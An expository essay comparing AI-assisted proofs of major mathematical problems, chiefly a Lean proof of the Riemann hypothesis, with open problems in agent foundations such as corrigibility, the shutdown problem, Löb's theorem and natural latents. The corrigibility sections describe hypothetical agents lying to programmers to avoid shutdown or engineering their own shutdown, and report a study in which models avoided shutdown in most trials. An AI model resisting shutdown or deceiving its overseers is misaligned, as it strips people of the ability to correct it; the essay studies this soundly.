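Using several checkers makes an undetected bug much less likely, because a mistake in one is unlikely to appear in another. Two of the checkers also come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming the usual axioms of set theory are consistent. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that some longer checks were still running the day after the statement, but that those that had finished had found no errors. It says the library also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, the family used to study primes with a given last digit. The library doesn't cover every *L*-function for which mathematicians have conjectured something similar.

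The Clay Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on the day of the announcement. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that the institute considers a prize only after a solution has appeared in a qualifying publication, at least two years have passed since then, and mathematicians have generally accepted it. The listing therefore doesn't indicate whether the institute doubts the proof. Under the same rules, none of the Navier–Stokes results could win a prize before late 2028.

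A human proof may also be on the way. On the same Friday, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete draft of more than 900 pages that he had worked on for almost 12 years without AI. Brian Conrad of Stanford, his former thesis adviser, called it credible and without major gaps, but Masullo himself said it wasn't fit for submission. If it holds up, at least one person was able to prove the hypothesis without AI, though he needed far longer than six weeks.

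### Shorter versions

Alpöge wrote that a version of the proof in ordinary language would take more than 250,000 pages, and several newspapers repeated the figure as fact. On 23 November he explained that the figure was a joke and conceded that the Lean code contained a lot of obvious junk, according to HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*. According to the same article, Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London expects that mathematicians working together could reduce the proof to fewer than 10,000 pages, and perhaps fewer than 1,000.

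MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) reports that Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page note on 2 December. She drew on a simplification by Sernau and a guide by Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, and had help from ChatGPT. The note takes a weighted sum over certain primes and evaluates it only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. Holtz proves that if a certain average of these values grows slowly enough, the Riemann hypothesis is true. A single zero in the wrong place would make the sum swing upwards enough to push the average over the limit.

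But the note doesn't prove that the average grows slowly enough, which is the hardest part and the one that uses the theta lifts. A mathematician can now read why the inequality is sufficient but still has to rely on Lean for the proof of the inequality. The six pages are a useful explanation of the proof's overall plan, but they aren't directly comparable to the 17 million lines.

### Proof without understanding

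Tao acknowledged the progress but said "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did", according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. He compared it to strip-mining, which takes everything of value and leaves the land barren. Superinteressante describes his related idea of a "penumbra", the knowledge that surrounds a proof. People who spend months on a problem learn which approaches fail and why, and which steps of the final argument matter, and they write some of this down. Seventeen million lines of code contain the steps but do little to show which ones are important.

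Others criticised how Alpöge released the proof. Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to publish a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Granville found the four-page note messy and thought Alpöge should have explained the argument better before publishing it, according to Omni's *AI-chefen*, citing a report in *Nature*.

Alpöge concedes much of this. He wrote that he was presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics" (Mint, *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). He intends to learn the mathematics and write the argument up properly, and he expects people to simplify it enormously. James Maynard of Oxford, a Fields medallist, called the result a historic milestone. He had put the chance that it was correct at 98 or 99 percent before the Lean communities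 finished checking it. Maynard's view is compatible with Tao's, because a result can be a milestone even if people have so far learned little from it.

Mathematicians had discussed almost exactly this situation in a series of interviews recorded before the announcement. Jordan Ellenberg said that, for him, an enormous Lean proof that nobody could read wouldn't count as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, thought such a proof would be a great achievement even if nobody understood it at first, because researchers could split it up and study one part at a time. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto pointed out that a proof can be incomprehensible because it is badly explained or because it is too complicated for anyone to read in a lifetime. He expected mathematicians to work hard on understanding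 a badly explained proof, with help from AI.

People found much shorter versions of the October proofs within weeks, so the originals were badly explained. But those proofs started as papers of ordinary length, so we can't infer from them how far the Riemann proof can shrink. A readable proof likely exists, because the Lean code contains so much junk and the first simplifications came quickly, but it could still be the length of several books.

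Many papers assume the Riemann hypothesis, and their theorems are now unconditional, whether or not anyone understands the proof. But mathematicians need to understand the proof to use it to connect different branches of mathematics. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile told Scientific American that a correct proof that people understood would complete a dictionary between those branches.

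### New ideas and fixed targets

In March 2026 Tao said that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. The unit distance disproof made such a connection, between towers of number systems and a problem about points in the plane. Keating gave a similar account of November's quasi-Riemann proof, whose approach first struck him as completely different. If Alpöge's summary is accurate, the long chain of theta lifts could itself be a new idea, but it is too early to say because so few people have understood it.

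So it is hard to argue that AI can only recombine known techniques. But Claude had advantages that aren't always available. The Riemann hypothesis had been precisely stated since 1859, and Mathlib already contained a formal statement of it. The obvious test of any new idea was whether it brought the proof closer.

Inventing an intermediate target is a real creative achievement, whether by a person or an AI system, but it is easier to evaluate than inventing the main target. Nobody would have called Holtz's inequality about fourth powers interesting by itself. It is a good target because she could prove that the Riemann hypothesis follows from it. Someone who proposes a definition of an agent that accepts correction cannot justify it with such a theorem, because there is no original formal statement for the definition to imply.

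### Theoretical computer science

Theoretical computer science is the established field closest to agent foundations, since both deal with what programs can compute and what they can prove about other programs. The November Lean proof has some direct consequences there. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number is prime, but its correctness depended on the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians later found a slower test that doesn't need the hypothesis. Because the Lean proof covers Dirichlet *L*-functions, Miller's test no longer depends on an unproved assumption.

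The most famous question in computer science is whether P equals NP, or roughly, whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Within a week of the Riemann announcement, the chance of an answer before 2028 rose on prediction markets from 5 percent to more than half. Zvi considers this an overreaction, although he thinks the earlier figure was too low. The traders were responding to a proof in number theory, not to progress on P versus NP, so the odds are weak evidence of how well AI does in computer science.

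Lean also contains less computer science for an AI to build on. One reason may be the de Bruijn factor, which is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one. A September post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) suggests that this factor is very large in theoretical computer science, and that this is why people have formalised so few of the field's theorems. Length may matter less now that an AI can write millions of lines of Lean in a few weeks, provided someone has first stated the theorem.

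## What agent-foundations problems ask for

When Alpöge and Claude started work on the Riemann hypothesis, Mathlib already contained a formal statement of it. Research in agent foundations usually starts with a demand in ordinary language, for example that an AI should accept correction. Alex Altair, then an independent researcher, describes how he proceeds from there in *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023). He tries to clear up his confusion about a concept, explains it to other people, defines it mathematically, tries the definition on key examples and proves theorems about it. Sometimes the mathematics drifts away from the original example, and he has to analyse the example again.

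One of his concepts is optimisation, which he describes informally as steering a system's state into a smaller region of the possible states. A person building a house does this. But a ball rolling down a hill also ends up at the bottom from many starting points, and a bottle cap keeps water inside a bottle. If a formal definition counts the ball as an optimiser, somebody has to decide whether to accept that or change the definition, and that choice can't be settled by proof.

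### Corrigibility

Corrigibility is the best example of the whole process, because researchers have defined it, proved theorems about it and then had to revisit the definition. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a corrigible AI system as one that cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. Such a system should let them alter it or turn it off, avoid manipulating them, repair broken safety measures and make sure any systems it builds are corrigible too.

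This is too broad to put into a formula, so the paper studies an agent with a shutdown button. The agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and it chooses the action with the highest expected utility, meaning the average weighted by probability. Almost any such agent has a reason to protect itself, because it can usually achieve more of its goal if it keeps running. Soares and colleagues want a utility function that meets five conditions:

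1. The agent has an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to stop people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. It has an incentive to build subsystems and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

In their model, the agent takes one action, sees whether the programmers have pressed the button, and then takes a second action. The obvious design uses the normal utility *N* if nobody presses the button and a utility *S* that rewards shutting down if somebody does.

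Suppose the agent expects a utility of 10 without a press and 4 with one, and thinks a press is 50 percent likely. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. Lying to the programmers would cut the chance of a press to 10 percent, but the effort would lower the 10 to 9. The expected utility of lying is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5, so the agent lies.

Raising the reward for shutdown creates the opposite problem. If *S* were 20, the agent would want someone to press the button. Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent might do something harmful to persuade its programmers to shut it down.

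### Utility indifference

The natural fix is to make the two cases equally valuable. The idea comes from Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010), which describes a person ready to press a detonator and destroy an AI at the first sign of trouble. An intelligent AI would try to take control of the detonator or the person, so Armstrong asks what would happen if the AI were indifferent to the explosion.

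Soares and colleagues add a correction to the shutdown utility. For a first action *a*, the correction is:

*f*(*a*) = E[*N* | button not pressed, *a*] − E[*S* | button pressed, *a*]

Here E[*N* | button not pressed, *a*] is the expected normal utility if the agent takes action *a* and nobody presses the button. In the example, the correction for being honest is 10 − 4 = 6, so the agent now expects 10 without a press and 4 + 6 = 10 with one. If it lies, the correction is 9 − 4 = 5, and it expects 9 in both cases. It therefore prefers to be honest, and it would not give up even a small amount of normal utility to change the probability of a press.

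The agent also still shuts down when someone presses the button. By then it has taken its first action, so the correction is fixed and adds the same amount to every remaining option, which leaves shutting down as the best option according to *S*.

The design fails even though the algebra is right, because the agent no longer cares what happens after a press. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery. If the software stops the machines safely when someone presses the button, the utilities are 10 and 4, as before. Leaving this feature out saves time and raises the normal utility to 10.1, but the machines would then keep running after a shutdown command, which lowers the shutdown utility to −1,000. The correction becomes 10.1 − (−1,000) = 1,010.1, which brings the total after a press back up to 10.1, so the agent leaves the feature out. Soares and colleagues prove that it would do so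 however small the saving and however great the harm, which violates condition 4.

The design also gives the agent a reason to press its own button. Suppose a coin toss determines its normal utility, which is 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent just watches, its expected utility is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected normal utility without a press is 10, and the correction makes a press worth 10 too. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm has no effect on the coin, and this violates condition 3.

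*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an online explainer, illustrates a related problem with a casino game. One box contains $100 if a hidden coin shows heads and nothing if it shows tails. Another contains $50, which you get only if somebody presses a button. Before seeing the coin, you have no reason to press the button, since each box is worth $50 on average. Once you see tails, you have a reason to press it, because your information has changed while the compensation has stayed fixed. An agent that acts over a long period would therefore need a new correction after every observation. The arm is a harder problem, because the correction fails there even when the agent calculates it properly.

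Soares and colleagues think that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical actions might fix the coin case, but they are more pessimistic about the shutdown mechanism. Their conditions 4 and 5 conflict. An agent that pursued its normal goal perfectly until someone pressed the button would use no resources to stay easy to shut down, but an agent that protected its shutdown mechanism above all else might use enormous resources checking it repeatedly. Somebody has to decide how much the agent should devote to this protection, because the original demand doesn't specify it. The demand also doesn't define shutting down, and an agent halfway through constructing a building could endanger people by stopping all its machinery at once.

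### New statements of the shutdown problem

Researchers therefore went back to defining the problem. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) still uses the five conditions, but other researchers have changed them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a version by the philosopher Elliott Thornley with only three requirements: the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad then replaces the button with any request to shut down, limits the problem to particular circumstances, and drops the rule against causing a request. If an agent's actions would lead to a catastrophe, he sees no reason to assume that it shouldn't encourage people to turn it off.

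An agent that asked people to shut it down in an emergency could therefore pass Thorstad's test and fail the 2015 test. This is a disagreement about what people should want from such an agent, and mathematics can't resolve it.

Theorems can still show what follows from each version. Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, an agent will try to prevent a button press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it has interfered with the button. Thorstad notes that some natural solutions involve rejecting this assumption. Designers can use the theorem to see which assumptions they could give up.

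*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) claims to meet all five of the original conditions. Nayebi first proves that no single reward can meet them in every environment of a certain type, where the agent can, among other things, tamper with its own reward. He then replaces the single reward with five, ranked so that the agent never trades a higher one for a lower one. From highest to lowest, they reward waiting for a human's decision, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. He proves that the best policy in a one-step game is always to wait, and he proves a weaker guarantee for agents that act over many steps and create other agents.

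But this doesn't settle whether the five rewards capture corrigibility. The reward for truthfulness, for example, requires only that every message be true, so an agent could get the full reward while misleading someone by choosing which true things to tell them. Soares and colleagues had already objected to adding separate penalties for deception and other bad behaviour, because an agent that wanted to deceive its programmers would look for methods the penalties didn't cover. Nayebi's ranking ensures that the task can't outweigh the safety rewards, but this helps only if those rewards have no such gaps.

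### The Löbian obstacle

Condition 4 is about an agent that builds another agent. Even without a shutdown button, it is surprisingly hard to specify when the builder should trust what it builds. MIRI's *New report* (2015), a post announcing a paper by Fallenstein and Soares, describes the aim as reliable reasoning about an agent's future versions, which may be far more intelligent. By analogy with a repeating pattern of tiles, researchers say an agent "tiles" if it can create successors that keep its goals or other important properties.

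An early idea was that an agent should act only if it can prove that the action is safe. Suppose such an agent wants to build a more intelligent successor that follows the same rule. The agent can't check the successor's actions in advance, because the successor will think of things that the agent can't. It therefore needs a general guarantee that any action the successor proves safe really is safe.

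Löb's theorem, from 1955, rules out this guarantee if the two agents use the same logic. It says that if a formal system strong enough to reason about its own proofs can prove "if X is provable in this system, then X is true", it can also prove X. For example, a system that proves "if 0 = 1 is provable in this system, then 0 = 1" can also prove 0 = 1, so it is inconsistent. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system can trust itself only when it already has the answer. The agent could therefore trust its successor's judgement that an action is safe only if it could prove this itself. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

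An agent could avoid the theorem by giving its successor a weaker logic, but each generation would then reason less powerfully than the last. The problem also applies to an agent's own reasoning. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that a machine about to rewrite its code can't confirm that the reasoning it has used so far is sound. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent if an agent can use them to reason about itself, and proposes two that stay consistent.

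Another response is to ask for less than proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. The paper instead defines one agent as trusting another if the first wouldn't prefer to modify the second, given the chance. An agent tiles if it trusts its later self in this sense.

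They apply the definition to updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew its situation. In an early version of the theory, the agent chooses each action separately, which can lead to a worse result. Suppose you ask an agent to press a red or green button, erase its memory of the choice, tell it that this is the second time, and ask again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. Pressing green both times is the best plan, but if the agent thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that it presses red on the other occasion, it expects more money from red. In a later version, the agent avoids this problem by choosing the whole plan at once.

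Demski and colleagues prove that the later version never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that only its outward behaviour affects its success. They still call the result "not very satisfying", because the agent makes all its decisions in a single calculation and so never has to trust one it hasn't already worked out. For the earlier version, they prove a similar theorem by assuming that the agent doesn't fall into traps like the one with the buttons. They aren't satisfied with that either, since it amounts to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good. They then try other assumptions. Lean could certify these proofs, but it couldn't have shown that the theorems didn't explain trust.

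### Counterfactuals

An agent that can prove facts about its own behaviour can choose the worse of two options. Suppose it can take either $5 or $10. It looks for proofs of what each choice leads to and takes whichever has the better proven result. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* explains how such an agent can end up taking the $5.

If the agent proved the claim "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing", it would take the $5, and the first half of the claim would be true. The second half would also be true, because in ordinary logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, and the agent doesn't take the $10. So if the agent can prove the claim, the claim is true. The agent can work this out about itself, and by Löb's theorem it can then prove the claim, so it takes the $5 for a reason that is logically valid but obviously bad.

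Telling the agent not to give in to such proofs leads to another problem. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a dilemma for an agent that finds a proof of what it will do. If the agent goes along with the proof, it is vulnerable to spurious proofs like the one about the $5. If it is willing to defy the proof, it faces the troll bridge problem, in which a troll will destroy a bridge if the agent crosses it and the agent's logic is inconsistent.

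Suppose the agent crosses only if its logic supports crossing, and suppose it could prove that crossing would destroy the bridge. If it crossed anyway, its logic would be inconsistent, and the troll would destroy the bridge. So if the agent can prove that crossing destroys the bridge, crossing does destroy it. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove that crossing destroys the bridge, so it never crosses, even though its logic is consistent and the bridge is safe.

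Researchers need an account of what "if I took the $10" should mean when the agent isn't going to take it. One candidate, used by Demski and colleagues, is conditional probability. An agent that is unsure what it will do can calculate how much money it expects given that it takes the $10. But if it is certain that it will take the $5, taking the $10 has probability zero, and the usual formula for conditional probability divides by zero. Researchers can test proposals on cases like these, but they haven't agreed on what a correct theory has to satisfy.

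### Concepts and condensation

Someone who wants an AI to protect people or shut down safely needs the AI to share roughly their concepts of a person and of safety. Researchers want to know when two minds that learn from the same world form matching concepts. Natural latents are one attempt at an answer, and another is condensation, a theory Sam Eisenstat developed. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen lists understanding concepts as a current project that will build on condensation.

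Condensation is similar to compression, but it also takes into account how easily you can look things up. Suppose you toss three coins, A, B and C. One report gives the results of A and B, and another gives those of A and C. You could store everything in a single three-bit file, which is as short as possible, but anyone who wanted only the first report would have to read all three bits to get two. It is better to keep separate files for A, B and C, with A's labelled as relevant to both reports. The total is still three bits, and you can now recover either report by reading two. The file for A serves as a concept because it contains what the reports have in common.

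Eisenstat proved, roughly, that if two people organise the same information efficiently enough in this sense, their files can be translated into each other. This would explain why different minds could share concepts. However, a perfect arrangement often doesn't exist. For example, two coins that match 90 percent of the time share about half a bit of information, but no file that you could work out from either coin alone contains it. The theory therefore has to allow some inefficiency, and someone has to decide how much.

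The result also depends on how one divides the observations. If each of the three coins had its own report, no two reports would overlap, and A would no longer be a shared concept. The theorems take this division as given. They also leave open whether condensation describes the concepts that people or AI systems actually use.

### Logical induction

Agent foundations has also had clear successes, such as logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and several colleagues published in 2016. The informal problem was how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements you haven't proved or disproved. Ordinary probability theory doesn't solve this, because it requires you to be certain of every logical truth from the start. Yet a mathematician can reasonably think an unproved conjecture is 90 percent likely to be true.

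People had proposed various properties that good probabilities should have, but it was unclear how to satisfy many of them at once. Garrabrant and his colleagues found a single criterion, which treats the probability of a statement as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true. Traders are reasonably fast computer programs that use past prices to decide what to buy and sell. The prices satisfy the criterion if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

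For example, suppose that a tenth of the digits of π that nobody has calculated yet are 7s, and that no fast program can find a pattern in them. If shares in statements like "this digit of π is a 7" stayed at 30 cents, a trader could keep selling them. It would receive 30 cents for each share and pay out $1 about one time in ten, for an average profit of 20 cents. The total profit would grow without limit, so prices that satisfy the criterion must settle near 10 cents.

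The team proved that such prices converge, satisfy the laws of probability in the limit, and reflect patterns in provable statements long before the proofs appear. The prices also come to show trust, in a certain sense, in their own later values. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because this kind of trust doesn't require certainty. The team also described an algorithm that satisfies the criterion, but it is far too slow to use.

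The main achievement was the criterion, because without it there was no theorem to prove. The theorems are also good evidence that the criterion is adequate, since one simple condition implied many properties that people had wanted for separate reasons. The criterion adapts an old argument that someone whose beliefs break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. The new step was to require protection only against traders with limited computing power. But the guarantees mostly concern the long run, so they don't establish how good the probabilities are on any particular day.

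### The grain-of-truth problem

The grain-of-truth problem is the closest thing in agent foundations to an ordinary open problem. It comes from game theory. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer published a theorem about people who play the same game repeatedly and learn how their opponents behave. If each player's initial beliefs give at least some weight (the "grain of truth") to what the others will actually do, the players eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone.

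The problem is to find a large set of strategies that includes the best responses to uncertainty about which of them an opponent is using. A tiny set is easy to find. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better in any one round by betraying the other. The best response to someone who always betrays you is always to betray them, so a set containing only "always betray" works. But a player who believed that everyone follows that strategy would learn nothing about their opponents.

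Enlarging the set to include every strategy a computer program can carry out doesn't work, because no program can work out the best response to all possible programs. An opponent who reasons as you do therefore uses a strategy outside the set, and you assign that strategy zero probability.

In 2016 Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein solved the problem with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to give a particular output, even if the program consults the same device. A program could query the oracle about whether it will output 1 and then do the opposite, so the oracle answers at random in borderline cases. If it answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and neither answer is wrong. Programs with access to the oracle can carry out every ordinary computable strategy, and they can also carry out best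 responses to each other's strategies.

The requirement that a set of strategies contain its own best responses was stated exactly before anyone could meet it. It didn't specify how large the set had to be, but a set containing every computable strategy is clearly large enough to be interesting, so there was little left to dispute once the proof was correct.

### Between mathematics and science

Altair argues in an August 2025 post on GreaterWrong that agent foundations is neither quite mathematics nor quite science. Mathematicians can study any axioms they like, even if nothing in the world corresponds to them. Researchers in agent foundations want to understand something real, so a beautiful theorem about the wrong object is no use to them. But they work almost entirely by thinking and proving theorems, and they are still looking for the right mathematical objects.

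Altair doesn't think experiments would help him. The powerful agents he is concerned about don't exist yet, and he considers it too dangerous to build them just to find out how they behave. He believes people already have the information they need about agents but lack understanding. He takes computability theory as his model. In 1936, Alan Turing worked out what a computer could do, and Altair doubts that Turing settled any of the difficulties by experiment.

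A commenter on the post disagrees, arguing that most elegant mathematics never applies to anything and that we remember Turing and Einstein because they are exceptions. The commenter suggests that computation may be unusually easy to formalise. They add that humans and current AI systems are both somewhat agent-like, and doubt that a theory that explains nothing about either would be reliable for more powerful systems. Another commenter replies that most experiments lead nowhere too, and that many basic scientific ideas, including Galileo's, came largely from thought. The first commenter answers that scientists then tested those ideas.

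The history of corrigibility gives some support to Altair. The coin and arm thought experiments showed that utility indifference was inadequate without anyone having to build anything. But a thought experiment can show only whether a definition matches what people want, not whether real AI systems resemble the agents in the definition, which is the critic's strongest point.

Experiments can also be hard to interpret without a definition. Thorstad discusses a 2026 study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 AI models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown in at least 88 percent of trials. When researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models how to let the shutdown happen, the models stopped resisting. They may have been protecting themselves earlier,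 or they may have been confused about which instruction to follow. With a good definition of corrigibility, researchers would know which further tests could distinguish these explanations.

### Comparison with solved mathematical problems

Some problems in agent foundations are mathematical. The grain-of-truth problem was one, and so is the question of when a natural latent exists. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can always determine whether an agent that someone has tampered with will ever stop being corrigible, which is an ordinary theorem of computability theory once he has fixed his definitions. Even Erdős problem 728 had to be reworded, but people agreed on a version within days. The table compares four solved mathematical problems with the six from agent foundations.

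| Problem | Agreed statement | Checkable answer | Existing tools | What counts as solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions | Yes, since 1939 | Yes, by hand or computer | Elementary algebra | A map that meets the condition but has no inverse |
| Unit distance conjecture | Yes, since 1946 | Yes, a proof | Towers of number systems from the 1960s | A proof or disproof of Erdős's conjecture |
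| Erdős problem 728 | Yes, after people repaired the wording | Yes, a Lean proof | Kummer's theorem on carries | A proof of the repaired version |
| Riemann hypothesis | Yes, since 1859 | Yes, a Lean proof | Stepanov's method and theta lifts | A proof or disproof |
| Grain-of-truth problem | Yes, except for the size of the set | Yes, a proof | Game theory and computability theory | A large set of strategies that contains its own best responses |
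| Logical induction | Not until 2016 | Yes, once the criterion existed | Probability theory and betting arguments | A convincing criterion and an algorithm that satisfies it |
| Corrigibility | No, several versions compete | Only for a chosen version | Expected utility theory | An accepted definition and a design that meets it |
| Trusting a successor | No, although Löb's theorem is exact | Only for a chosen definition of trust | Provability logic and decision theory | A realistic account that doesn't assume its own conclusion |
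| Counterfactuals | No | Only on test cases | Logic and conditional probability | An accepted meaning for "if I did otherwise" |
| Concept formation | No, only candidate definitions | Only for a chosen definition | Information theory | A definition that fits the concepts people and AI systems use |

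## What AI has proved in agent foundations so far

The clearest test of AI on an agent foundations problem is a conjecture about natural latents. In August 2026, the researcher David Lorell posted a Lean proof of the conjecture that he had produced with language models. Specialists had been trying to prove it for more than a year, and a proof that Lorell and a colleague published in 2025 had turned out to be wrong.

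### Two kinds of natural latent

A natural latent captures what two observations have in common. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* gives the example of rolling a biased die 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The die's bias is a natural latent because it satisfies two properties, mediation and redundancy. Mediation means that once you know the bias, the first set of rolls gives you almost no more information about the second. Redundancy means that you can estimate the bias well from either set.

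Real data rarely fit these conditions exactly, so the theory measures how far a latent falls short, in bits. One bit is the information in a fair coin toss. If *X* and *Y* are the two observations and *V* is the latent, there are three errors:

- *I*(*X*;*Y* | *V*) is how much *X* and *Y* still reveal about each other once you know *V*.
- *I*(*V*;*X* | *Y*) is how much *X* reveals about *V* beyond what *Y* does.
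- *I*(*V*;*Y* | *X*) is how much *Y* reveals about *V* beyond what *X* does.

A latent that has small errors on these three measures is a stochastic natural latent, and it may contain irrelevant noise. For example, it could include both the die's bias and the result of a coin toss. Including the toss would not change any of the three errors, because the toss is independent of the rolls.

A deterministic natural latent can't contain such noise. Its mediation error is the same, but its redundancy errors are *H*(*V* | *X*) and *H*(*V* | *Y*), which measure all the uncertainty about *V* that remains when you know only *X* or only *Y*. The coin toss would add one bit to each. A coarser latent, such as whether the die favours high numbers, has much smaller redundancy errors, because either set of rolls is usually enough to determine it.

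Deterministic latents are more useful than stochastic ones for comparing the concepts of different minds. If two people each find a perfect deterministic latent in the same pair of observations, each can work out the other's latent from their own. Two stochastic latents might contain different noise. John Wentworth and Lorell, who developed the theory, write in *Natural Latents* (2025) that an earlier paper of theirs used stochastic latents and needed an "ugly and confusing caveat" throughout.

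But stochastic latents are easier to look for in data. Wentworth and Lorell therefore wanted to prove that wherever there is a good stochastic latent, there is also a deterministic one that is nearly as good. In the form that Lorell eventually proved, the conjecture is that some constant *C* works for every *X*, *Y* and *V*, in the sense that a function *G* of *X* and *Y* always exists with

*I*(*X*;*Y* | *G*) + *H*(*G* | *X*) + *H*(*G* | *Y*) ≤ *C* × [*I*(*X*;*Y* | *V*) + *I*(*V*;*X* | *Y*) + *I*(*V*;*Y* | *X*)].

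This is easy when the errors on the right are all zero. Suppose two playing cards always have the same colour but are otherwise unrelated. The possible pairs form two blocks, red and black. Any perfect latent has to determine the colour, and you can discard everything else it contains as noise. With small errors, the blocks are no longer cleanly separated, and it is no longer obvious what to keep.

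### An example with two coins

Let *X* be a fair coin toss, and let *Y* be a report of the result that is wrong 10 percent of the time. One deterministic latent is a constant. Its redundancy errors are zero because nobody can be uncertain about it, but its mediation error is 0.531 bits, the information that *X* and *Y* share. Another is *X* itself, which has no mediation error but has a redundancy error of 0.469 bits, the uncertainty about *X* that remains when only *Y* is known. Its total error of 0.469 bits is the lowest that any deterministic latent can achieve here.

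A latent *V* with some randomness can do better. When *X* and *Y* agree, *V* takes their shared value 95 percent of the time and the opposite value 5 percent of the time. When they disagree, another fair coin toss determines *V*. The mediation error is then 0.079 bits and the redundancy errors are 0.095 bits each, for a total of about 0.27 bits. The best deterministic latent's total error is therefore about 1.7 times as large, so *C* must be at least about 1.7.

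In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen ran numerical searches and found that latents of this shape did best. They varied how often *X* and *Y* agree, and the largest ratio they found was about 1.82. When *X* and *Y* could each take three values, the largest reliable ratios were around 1.79. They took this as moderately strong evidence for the conjecture, although their optimiser often got stuck on poor solutions, a problem that quickly worsened as the number of values grew.

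### The first proof and its flaw

In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof. They spent most of the next four months working on the problem themselves, and in August they published a proof with a constant of 9 in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025).

The first step was to resample the latent. With the die, this means discarding the true bias and drawing a new one at random, using only the second set of rolls as evidence. The first set of rolls then gives no information about the new bias beyond what the second set gives, so one redundancy error is exactly zero. One of their earlier theorems implied that the other errors grew by at most a fixed factor. In the second step, they considered latents of this kind for which no error could be reduced without increasing another. They showed that the values of such a latent can be merged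 until the second set of rolls determines it exactly.

Harwood and Gillen studied the proof to try to lower the constant. After about 20 hours, they found that the theorem behind the first step was false. The theorem's proof scaled two sets of probabilities down until the differences between them were tiny, then dropped the smaller terms of an approximation. But the dropped terms depend on the ratios between the probabilities, which scaling doesn't change. For example, 0.0002 and 0.0001 are closer together than 0.02 and 0.01, but the first number is still twice the second.

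Gillen at first mistook a counterexample for a rounding error and spent a day looking for the bug. Lorell then helped strengthen the counterexamples until they showed that resampling could multiply the error by any amount. Lorell and Wentworth thought there was a more than 80 percent chance that this was fatal to a large part of their theory.

While trying to repair the proof, Wentworth and Lorell proved a small theorem after some back and forth with a language model. The theorem is that if you force the latent to depend only on *X*, and then force the result to depend only on *Y*, the total error is at most the sum of the errors from doing each one separately to the original latent. Its proof takes only a few lines and relies on a standard inequality about logarithms. They hoped the theorem would rescue the main result, but it wasn't enough.

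Harwood and Gillen also tried to prove the conjecture from scratch. Three deterministic latents are always available: keep nothing, keep *X*, or keep *Y*. The best of them has a total error equal to the smallest of *I*(*X*;*Y*), *H*(*X* | *Y*) and *H*(*Y* | *X*). Harwood and Gillen hoped to show that every stochastic latent has a total error of at least some fixed fraction of that minimum, which would have proved the conjecture.

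A commenter pointed out that this can't work in general. If two strings of 2,000 random bits have the same first half and unrelated second halves, the shared half is a latent with no error, but all three quantities are 1,000 bits.

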